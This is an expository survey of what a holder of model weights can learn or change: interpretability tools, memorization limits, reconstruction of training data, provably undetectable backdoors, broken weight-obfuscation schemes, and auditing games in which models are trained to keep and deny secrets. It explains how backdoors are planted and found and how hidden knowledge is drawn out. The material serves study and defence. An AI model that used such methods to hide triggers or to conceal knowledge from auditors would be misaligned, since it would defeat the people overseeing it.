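# How Better Interpretability Changes What It Means to Hold a Model's Weights

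## What model weights are and how their holder can use them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, fixed by training, that together with the model's architecture determine what the model does. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and some standard software has the model. Some developers publish the file as an open-weight model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. People have mostly treated the file as a tool that its holder could run or adjust, but the holder could not find out what it contained. Interpretability, which is research into what happens inside trained networks, has begun to change this, though unevenly. This matters for questions such as what a thief gains by stealing a model and whether a model contains a copy of someone's novel.

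### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The weights here are eight numbers: a 1 on each of the four connections from inputs to hidden units, the two constants 0 and −1, and the 1 and −2 that multiply the hidden units at the end. They stay the same whatever the input. The activations are the intermediate numbers h₁ and h₂, which the network computes afresh for each input.

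| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function known as "exclusive or". The eight numbers are not labeled with this function, but a person can work it out because there are only four cases to check.

A language model does the same sort of arithmetic on a far larger scale. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

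*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models. The one labeled "7B" has 9.0 billion weights, which take up 18 GB at two bytes each, and it passes lists of 4,096 numbers through 36 layers. The largest has 379 billion weights, which take up 758 GB, also at two bytes each. The training data the team released totals 21.6 TB, about 1,200 times the size of the "7B" model's weights.

Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one 30-billion-weight model at 56.9 GiB with 16 bits per weight and 29.0 GiB with eight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses a four-bit format, and its download is 1.56 TB according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The file fits on a single two-terabyte drive, though running such a model takes server hardware.

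### Levels of access

Someone with a chat window has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who never types the trigger sees only normal behaviour.

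Some interfaces also return token probabilities, though providers usually limit how many tokens they list. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) surveys commercial interfaces and reports a common maximum of 20 tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return token probabilities.

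Even a short list of log-probabilities can reveal that a model has been changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log-probabilities across small batches of replies. They tested this on 290 deliberately altered copies of five open models. The method distinguished altered copies from originals with a score of 0.915, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), although one common lightweight kind of fine-tuning remained hard to detect. Checking a model this way every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, while asking it a hundred exam questions every hour would cost $332 and detect changes slightly less well.

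Token probabilities can also leak a little information about the weights file. The score list always equals the unembedding matrix times a list of d numbers, where d is the model's internal width. Score lists therefore vary in at most d independent directions, and an outsider who collects enough of them can find d by counting those directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how to rebuild the full score list from an interface that returned only the top few scores, using a setting that let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose.

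With a fine-tuning interface, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and serves that copy. The customer never receives the weights. Charnock and colleagues class this, along with token probabilities, as "grey-box" access. They value it because it brings out behaviour that ordinary prompting does not, and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

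White-box access means having the weights, and so being able to inspect and change everything inside the model. The holder can see every activation, compute gradients (how the result would shift if each weight moved slightly) and train the model towards any objective. No provider filters or logs the requests, and none can withdraw the service. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a compromise for auditors called "de facto white-box" access, in which they can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. Developers restrict copying because they cannot take the weights back once someone has copied them, which is also why the research organisation RAND ranks companies' defences on a scale of five security levels.

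### Running, modifying and reading

A holder can use weights in three ways. The first is to run the model, which means feeding it inputs and using its outputs. The second is to modify the weights by training the model further, deleting part of it or merging it with another model. In the small network above, changing the last weight from −2 to −1 turns "exclusive or" into plain "or", because the output becomes h₁ − h₂, which is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

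Reading means getting information from the weights, or from the activations they produce, rather than from the model's answers. It overlaps with running, since the model produces activations only while it processes an input. Someone using a chat window can only run the model, while a fine-tuning interface also lets them modify it within the provider's limits. Serious reading requires white-box access or a developer willing to share activations.

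### Why reading seemed impractical

For a long time, researchers typically viewed weights as the end product of training and put their effort into data and architectures, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

There were good technical reasons for pessimism too. Swapping the two hidden units of the small network, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function. Each layer of K2-Horizon's 7B model has a block of 12,288 such units, which could be in any order. The number of possible orders for just one of the 36 layers has about 45,000 digits. So the position of a number in the file means nothing by itself, and comparing two separately trained models weight by weight is pointless unless someone first lines up their units. Han and colleagues describe algorithms for doing this.

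A second obstacle is that a neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), researchers have found some neurons with one clear meaning, but most mix several unrelated ones. Knowing that neuron 5,000 is active may therefore still leave several possible meanings.

Some of this difficulty comes from the way people train models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then isolate small circuits whose parts matched natural concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains each weight in such models by the inputs on which it should matter, then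 checks that deleting the weight hurts performance on those inputs but not on others. But sparsity reduces capability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An ordinary model has billions, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to divide them into meaningful pieces.

### Tools that need inputs

Three of the standard reading tools work on activations, so the user has to run text through the model first. Here, h is the list of activations at some layer.

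A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The linear version computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1. The user collects examples with known labels (true and false statements, say), runs them, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. In the small network, a probe with w = (0, 10) and b = −5 gives 0.99 when both inputs are 1 and 0.01 otherwise. The network's output is 0 both for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so here the probe picks up a distinction that the output hides. The catch is that somebody has to think of the property beforehand and find labelled examples of it.

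The logit lens needs no labels. It takes the model's own last step and applies it early, to the activations of a middle layer:

q = softmax(U · norm(h))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. Middle layers do not always use the same format as the last one, however, and Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, note that the direct readout can be a poor guide to the final prediction. Trained lenses therefore replace h with Lh + c, a correction fitted separately at each point in the model. These corrections used to be too expensive for models above 20 billion weights; Pettyjohn and colleagues found a cheaper form and fitted 482 of them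 to a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They also caution that a lens only observes. That a word shows up at layer 30 does not prove that the model's answer depends on it.

With a sparse autoencoder the user need not guess in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, each meant to stand for one concept:

f = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f is usually much longer than h, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from it. Training minimises

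‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all the features, so minimizing the loss leaves nearly all of them at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this loss on a model with 70 million weights, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses both terms. The features have no names. A person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what those texts have in common, and the guess can be wrong.

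### Tools that use the numbers alone

Other methods never run the model. The simplest multiplies a neuron's weights by the unembedding matrix, z = Uw, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron pushes the model towards. If the neuron mixes several concepts, these tokens will be a mix too. To separate the concepts, Avrahamy and colleagues rotate w until a few tokens score very high and the rest score close to zero, a sign that the new direction represents one concept. They then set those tokens aside and repeat the process, up to 50 times per neuron.

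To check the results, they had a language model describe each direction and write texts that fitted the description. They then measured whether those texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. In a middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 71% of the descriptions passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for chance. In an early layer of a smaller Gemma model, 46% passed, compared with 34% for the better autoencoder method and 17% for chance. The directions come from the weights alone, but the model that described them was also shown texts that activated the neuron.

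A holder can also compute cruder measures, such as statistics of the weight matrices that predict how well a model will generalise. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reviews these measures and discusses weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads, writes or edits another network's weights without gradient training.

The weight difference is the change in weights between a base model and a version trained further from it:

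ΔW = W′ − W

Subtracting one model's weights from another's is easy, but the resulting difference can be hard to understand. In the small network, the difference between the "exclusive or" version and the "or" version is seven zeros and a +1. To understand the +1, a reader must already know that h₂ responds only when both inputs are on. Differences between real models can involve billions of small changes, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences as "not generally interpretable".

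Their own method relies on running the model. They made 4,760 altered copies of a model, each of which favored a particular topic only after receiving a secret code. They used 4,660 of the copies to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes an altered model answer when asked what topic its training was about. They kept the other 100 for testing.

### What a reader might recover

The contents that someone might hope to read out of a model fall into five kinds:

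- Training text. Memorization is the storage in the weights of enough information to reproduce a specific piece of training data, and extraction is actually getting it back out.
- Facts the model was trained to withhold. To study these, researchers build secret-keeping models, which know and use a fact while denying that they know it.
- The training recipe: what data and methods the developer used, and whether they included distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities.
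- Learned algorithms, meaning procedures like the "exclusive or" above that no programmer wrote.
- Knowledge no person has, such as a pattern in biology or an idea in chess that the model uses and nobody has described.

With all five, having the weights mattered only if reading the internals recovered more than running the model would have. Goel and colleagues' experiment compared the two. On a five-point scale of how close the guess came to the hidden topic, their adapter scored 4.76, while asking the altered model directly scored 1.21 and a set of twenty chat questions scored 1.38. But when the questioner knew the secret trigger code, the twenty questions did about as well as the adapter.

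Twenty questions is also a modest effort, and a more determined interrogator might have done better, so any result of this sort depends on how hard somebody first tried questioning the model. The adapter also had an advantage, because it had trained on thousands of cases with the same kind of secret. Goel and colleagues found it essentially useless when the task changed from naming a hidden topic to summarising news stories the model had learned.

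The test is easiest to apply to training text, because there is an original to compare against. It is hardest to apply to knowledge that no person has, because people can run a model and watch it use a skill repeatedly without learning the idea behind it.

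## Theoretical limits on what weights store and what they can hide

A file cannot hold more information than its own size. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB, so it can store at most 16 GB of information, however it is trained. Researchers have to measure how much of that capacity training uses.

### Bits per parameter

Ordinary text is awkward for this purpose because it has patterns. A model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence, or it may just know English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got round this by training models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random pick from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to write down. A string therefore contained 704 bits. For N strings, the amount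 a model had memorized was

M = 704N − Σ log₂(1/p(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to string x, and the sum runs over all N strings. A model that knows a string perfectly gives it p = 1, and all 704 bits count as memorized. A model that merely guesses gives it p = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and none of them do.

When trained on few strings, the models memorized all of them. As the number of strings grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the file). One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. The models had only 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions is an extrapolation. The figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to pack the data. Doubling the precision from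 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used almost none of the extra space.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for facts in invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but using 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter on random data, so capacity depends on the task and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its factual knowledge.

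Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute these experiments' shared finding that capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier work had, and searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each extra unit of width multiplied the number of facts the model could hold.

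The headline result doesn't get around the file-size limit, because it leaves out the embedding table. This table holds a list of numbers for every name in the data and grew along with the facts, so the whole file still grew at least as fast as its contents.

A similar caveat applies to a theorem, cited by Basareh and colleagues, that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. Recording a million independent yes-or-no answers takes a million bits by any method. To hold them in 1,000 parameters, each would have to carry 1,000 bits, while real weights have about 16.

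### Why a model cannot store everything but can store a book

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. The text takes up many terabytes, and compression can't shrink text by a factor of thousands. If the model spread its capacity evenly across the text, it would have one bit for every 520 tokens. A novel of 130,000 tokens would get 250 bits, enough for about 30 characters of plain text. The K2-Horizon "7B" model can hold about 4 GB, which is similarly small relative to its training text.

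So no such model contains its whole training set, but a model need not spread its capacity evenly. A 100,000-word novel is about 600 kilobytes of plain text, so 6,000 such novels would fit into 3.6 GB uncompressed. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model has stored a particular book word for word or not at all. Finding out requires trying to extract the book from that model.

Measurements confirm that memorization is uneven. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more carefully deduplicated English web text than it could hold. The sequences it memorized best tended to contain rare words, and 17 of the top 20 included text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence, and *Meta-memorization and memorization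 scaling laws in transformers* (2026) shows that large ones can do so after seeing it once. Low average memorization is therefore little assurance to someone whose unusual record appears once in a training set.

Weights can also hold information about a training text even when prompting the model does not reproduce it. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell very reliably whether a text had been in the training data, from how well the model predicted it (a score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5). Yet prompting the same model recovered none of the texts word for word.

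Conversely, when the training set was large enough, models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. A correct completion is then evidence that the model predicts text well, but only weak evidence that it memorized the passage.

### Solving for the training examples

An equation ties the weights of certain small classifiers to individual training examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) used it to recover training images from the weights.

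Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Write its output as Φ(θ; x), where θ is the list of all its weights and x is an input. Many different settings of θ would classify the training examples correctly. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent, if it runs long enough, heads towards settings with a special property. Up to an overall scale, they satisfy

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

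Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label, and ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero except for examples on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the two classes. So the weights θ are a weighted sum of gradients at the margin examples, and someone who has θ can treat those examples as unknowns and try to solve for them.

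In the simplest classifier, Φ = θ · x, the gradient is the example itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. That sum isn't enough to recover the examples, because many collections of examples have the same sum. A larger network gives more equations, one for each weight. Haim and colleagues' network for small colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights, compared with about 1.5 million unknowns for its 500 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

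The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the candidate images until the right side of the equation came close to the left. This recovered dozens of recognizable, slightly noisy training images. On a toy problem with 20 training points, the equation recovered all 20 from the weights, while a method that looks only for the inputs to which the network responds most strongly found 7. On photographs, that second method produced blurry composites.

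Large language models fail to meet nearly every condition of the theorem.

| Condition | Haim and colleagues' classifiers | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Two classes | A choice among many thousands of tokens |
| Architecture | Plain layers with ReLU, no connections that skip a layer | Attention, rescaling steps and skip connections |
| Training | A million passes over the data, to almost zero error | Usually a few passes, ending well above zero error |
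| Equations and unknowns | More weights than numbers in the data | 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, in Morris and colleagues' example |

Some of these conditions can be relaxed in practice. Haim and colleagues got good results from one network that didn't meet the architectural condition, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other training objectives. Still, *ImpMIA* (2025) describes these attacks as limited to simple networks and at most a few thousand examples.

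Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that even where the method applies, the equation can have infinitely many solutions. For example, if the training examples are single numbers, an example of 5 with multiplier 2 contributes 10 to the sum, and examples of 4 and 6 with multiplier 1 each also contribute 10 in total. As long as the same hidden units stay active, an attacker without other information cannot tell the real example from the pair. If the training data leaves some direction of the input space unused, the false solutions can lie arbitrarily far from the real data. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't prevent this, because the attacker does not know how many examples there were.

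Haim and colleagues had avoided the problem by giving their algorithm the range of pixel values. When Refael and colleagues shifted all the pixels by an amount the attacker did not know, the reconstructions got rapidly worse, and with a large shift they failed entirely. Their theory also implies that a network closer to the ideal end of training allows a wider range of false solutions. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions, but their algorithm used the known pixel range. Neither result settles what happens in language models, which Refael and colleagues leave to future work.

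### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Theory also limits what a holder can discover, even with access to all of a model's weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

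If the bank has only black-box access, a trainer can hide a backdoor from it in any kind of classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the trainer can do this so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the owner of a key can produce. Much of the internet already relies on such signatures.

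The proof for white-box access covers only narrower families of networks, all with a single layer of random features. For these networks, an inspector may have the complete network and the training data and still do no better than guess whether a backdoor is present. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also used in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Another assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but many people have tried to disprove them.

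*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random and fixed and that the later layers neither stretch nor squash differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that gets nearly the same output. Honestly trained networks also have such pairs of inputs, but the trainer who plants the backdoor knows how to find them, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find any in a feasible time. The weights of honestly trained and backdoored networks are so alike statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

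These theorems do not cover language models as companies train them. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a construction that extends to language models, but it requires cryptography that is far too slow to use, and even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

Researchers usually put backdoors into language models by a more ordinary route, doctoring the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that this route cannot give the same protection if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training on labelled examples can teach the rule to the attacker's model, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

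Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed reply when a sequence of 16 numbers met a secret condition. When the condition depended on one secret position, the attacker's model applied it correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the condition mixed all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, both accuracies were about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's model had memorized many of its training examples without learning the rule behind them.

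The hard part for the defender is getting the examples, because having the weights does not automatically provide inputs that set off the backdoor. When the trigger required every word or phrase in a set to appear, an existing tool for guessing triggers produced good enough examples for sets of up to about eight, but mostly failed at ten. The proofs therefore do not establish whether anyone can spot backdoors from weights in practice.

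### Secrets that are hard to find without any cryptography

Ordinary training can also produce secrets that are hard to recover. In one toy experiment, researchers trained small networks to accept only 16 secret strings of zeros and ones. They then searched for the strings by changing an input a few bits at a time and keeping the changes that raised the network's score.

When the rejected examples were random strings, the best search method recovered at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets on average, whatever the design of the network. The researchers then trained new networks to reject near misses, which are secrets with a few bits flipped. Searches still recovered most of the secrets from networks with one hidden layer, but only between 0.25 and 4.25 from those with two or three. This training hinders the search because the score no longer rises steadily as a guess gets closer to a secret.

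Reading the weights helped a little. The researchers trained a second network to guess the strings from the weights. For networks with three hidden layers and 64-bit secrets, it found 1.82 of the 16 strings in its first 16 guesses and 3.28 in its first 1,024, while the standard input searches found almost none. But a much simpler method, copying candidate strings from the signs of the weights, found 1.51. With 34-bit secrets, the second network found almost none. These networks are tiny, and a better method may exist. Still, the results show that a network can store information completely, without anyone trying to disguise it, and that running the network and reading its weights can both fail to recover it.

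### Weights that run but cannot be read

A developer might want this difficulty. If it could publish weights that people could run on their own computers but not read or modify, users would keep their data private and the developer would keep control of the model.

Cryptography already offers ways to compute with numbers while provably keeping them hidden. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than running a model normally, which currently rules them out for real-time or large-scale use. Schemes that need less computation disguise the weights with a mathematical transformation and protect them only if nobody can undo it.

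One of these is TaylorMLP, which other researchers proposed in 2024. It replaces some of a model's weights with a transformed version that gives nearly the same outputs but runs up to eight times more slowly, to discourage unauthorized use. Yang and colleagues applied it to six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, then recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovery took 20 seconds for the smallest model and less than ten minutes for the largest, on an ordinary machine without a graphics processor. The most expensive recovery would have cost 22 cents in rented computing.

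TaylorMLP had no proof that undoing it was hard, and Yang and colleagues set out what such a proof would have to establish. The weakest useful goal is to prevent recovery of the exact weights. A scheme could meet that goal and still fail to protect the owner, because an attacker might build a faster approximate copy, for example by distillation, without learning the original weights. TaylorMLP also does little against interpretability tools that work on activations, because it disguises only one type of layer, and anyone who runs the model still computes the activations that pass between layers.

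Schemes besides TaylorMLP have also failed. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examined several that scramble the weights of models stored on users' devices. An attacker who used the scrambled weights directly did worse than one with black-box access. An attacker who first recovered the weights did 1.45 times as well as one with black-box access, on average, compared with 1.46 times for an attacker who had the true weights from the start.

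Proofs that a scheme is secure or that a backdoor is undetectable apply to whole classes of models. They can show that something is possible, and a capacity bound can show that something is impossible. But nobody can tell from a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter whether a model contains a particular novel, or from the hardness of lattice problems whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. Finding out what a real model contains takes experiments, whose results are easiest to judge when the experimenter planted the contents being looked for.

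## Experiments on models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can test a reading method by hiding something in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. They choose a fact, train a model to use the fact while denying any knowledge of it, and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know the fact. The score is how often the auditor identifies the fact correctly. Researchers call these tests auditing games. The auditor can be a person but is usually another language model, which can play thousands of rounds.

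When an interpretability tool describes something inside an ordinary model, researchers usually can't tell whether the description is correct or merely plausible. In an auditing game they can check, because they trained the secret into the model themselves. They can compare an auditor who only questions the model with one who also sees its activations. They can also run the same tool on a copy that never learned the secret. If the tool reports the secret there too, its output is not evidence that a model has learned it.

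### Three kinds of planted secret

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes an early secret-keeping model that plays the word game Taboo, giving clues about a secret word without ever stating it. A larger experiment followed, with three kinds of secret:

- A word. A Gemma model with 9 billion weights gave clues about a word such as "gold". The word itself never appeared in the training examples, so the model had to infer it from 300 examples full of clues. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse when someone asked for the word.
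- An instruction. A Llama model with 70 billion weights learned to obey instructions written into its prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. It might answer a question about smartphones in the style of a telegram, without mentioning that it had an instruction to do so.
- The user's gender. One version of the Gemma model answered questions as if the user were a woman, and another as if the user were a man. Asked how much iron the user needed each day, the first gave 18 mg and the second 8 mg. Both learned to refuse when someone asked for the user's gender.

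The auditor was a language model smaller than the one it audited. In each round it received one prompt, one reply and the output of one technique, and then had one guess at the word or the gender. It had five guesses at the instruction, and another model scored the best of them on how close it was in meaning to the actual instruction.

Some techniques gave the auditor information from a middle layer: the top tokens from a logit lens, the tokens whose representations were closest to the activations, or descriptions of the most active sparse autoencoder features. None of these techniques compares the model with an earlier version.

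The strongest black-box technique was prefilling. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues. In a variant, the auditor has the model complete the user's side of the conversation instead, because training to keep a secret mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

These were the scores, in percent, when the prompt asked for the secret outright:

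| What the auditor had | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens closest to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| A prefilled reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A completion of the user's side | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The black-box techniques performed best in all three settings, by a wide margin for the instruction and a narrower one for gender. Nearly every technique failed to reveal the word. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English word itself, because a prefilled model often produced a wrong word instead of refusing. Combining the prefill with a request for the word in another language sharply raised the success rate.

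The internal methods were at a disadvantage here because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations won't reveal it. On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a clue, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the clue alone and 84% of the time with logit lens tokens. For gender, autoencoder descriptions raised its score from 52% to 85%. When the researchers took the logit lens tokens from the original Gemma model instead, the auditor's score on the word fell to 19%, so the useful signal came from training the model to keep the secret. They didn't try prefilling on these prompts, so we don't know whether it would have done better still.

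Prefilling counts as black-box because it uses only text. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow it, but someone who holds the weights can always do it, so some of their advantage over a chat user doesn't require interpretability.

### Exaggerating a weight difference

An experiment from 2026 got secrets out by altering the weights and then simply running the model. It used Qwen models that come in two versions, one with extra training in reasoning at length before answering and one without. The researchers subtracted one from the other and scaled the difference:

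W(α) = W_plain + α(W_reasoning − W_plain)

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary reasoning model, and larger values exaggerate whatever the reasoning training changed. By α = 4, a model might only repeat one word. Between roughly 1.3 and 2.5, the models still wrote coherently but kept their secrets less well.

The researchers tried this on models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion weights. They used the three kinds of secret above and a fourth, in which the prompt contained the answer to an exam question and the model could admit to using it or not. For the 8-billion-weight model, the success rate for the secret word rose from 3.1% to 25.5% at α = 2. For the 32-billion-weight model, the rate for the secret instruction rose from 0% to 18.8% at α = 2.5. In the best cases, the method brought out secrets about ten times as often as the ordinary reasoning model did. Slightly more than half of the 8-billion-weight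 model's leaks of the word appeared only in the reasoning text, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed them.

The method needs both versions of the model. To test whether the direction of the change mattered, the researchers also tried random changes of the same size, which need only the model under audit. Random changes didn't help reveal the word or the instruction, but for gender and the exam answers they worked about as well as the reasoning difference, or better. Some secrets therefore seem recoverable with almost any change to the model. All the models came from one family, and nobody has yet shown why the method works.

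### Describing what further training changed

Researchers can exaggerate a weight difference without understanding it, but Goel and colleagues tried to understand it, using the adapter that makes an altered model name its hidden topic. The adapter was trained only on models whose trigger was a secret code, but it still scored 4.66 out of 5 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of a message, and 4.58 when the character could appear anywhere.

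Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, but it got none of 100 test cases right on any of five models. They compare the task to reading a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. It is easy to see that the program can print "yes", but working out which input makes it do so may be infeasible. They offer this explanation as a guess, but it fits the wider pattern that a backdoor's behaviour is easier to find than its trigger.

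Running the adapter requires only the altered model, but building it also required the base model and the labelled copies. It works only on models descended from that base.

*Watch the Weights* avoids the labelled copies but needs the base model for every reading. It breaks the weight difference into simple pieces by singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

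Each piece responds to one direction in its input, vᵢ, and adds another direction, uᵢ, to its output, with strength σᵢ. The strongest pieces correspond to behaviours that the fine-tuning added. A monitor can check how closely the model's activations line up with these directions as the model runs. On models with backdoors that bypass the safety mechanisms, this method stopped up to 100% of attacks while raising a false alarm less than 1.2% of the time. The monitor detects a trigger when somebody uses it, which is easier than identifying the trigger beforehand.

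Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) made a more ambitious attempt in *Imprint Reader*, which they describe as a way for models to account for their own learning. They trained one model, the Reader, to describe any small update to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, whether the update taught a new fact or a new habit. They add the update to the Reader's own weights and ask a question that doesn't hint at the subject, such as what knowledge has just changed. Training covered 8,592 facts and 8,592 habits. In a quarter of the training rounds, the update was empty or random, and the correct response was to report that it contained nothing.

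The Reader made 100 attempts to describe each update it had not seen before. At least one attempt was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. The practical success rate is lower, because an auditor without the answer key wouldn't know which attempt to believe. The Reader did get some information from the updates, since it gave the correct description about 13% more probability per token with the matching update in place than with a different update of the same type.

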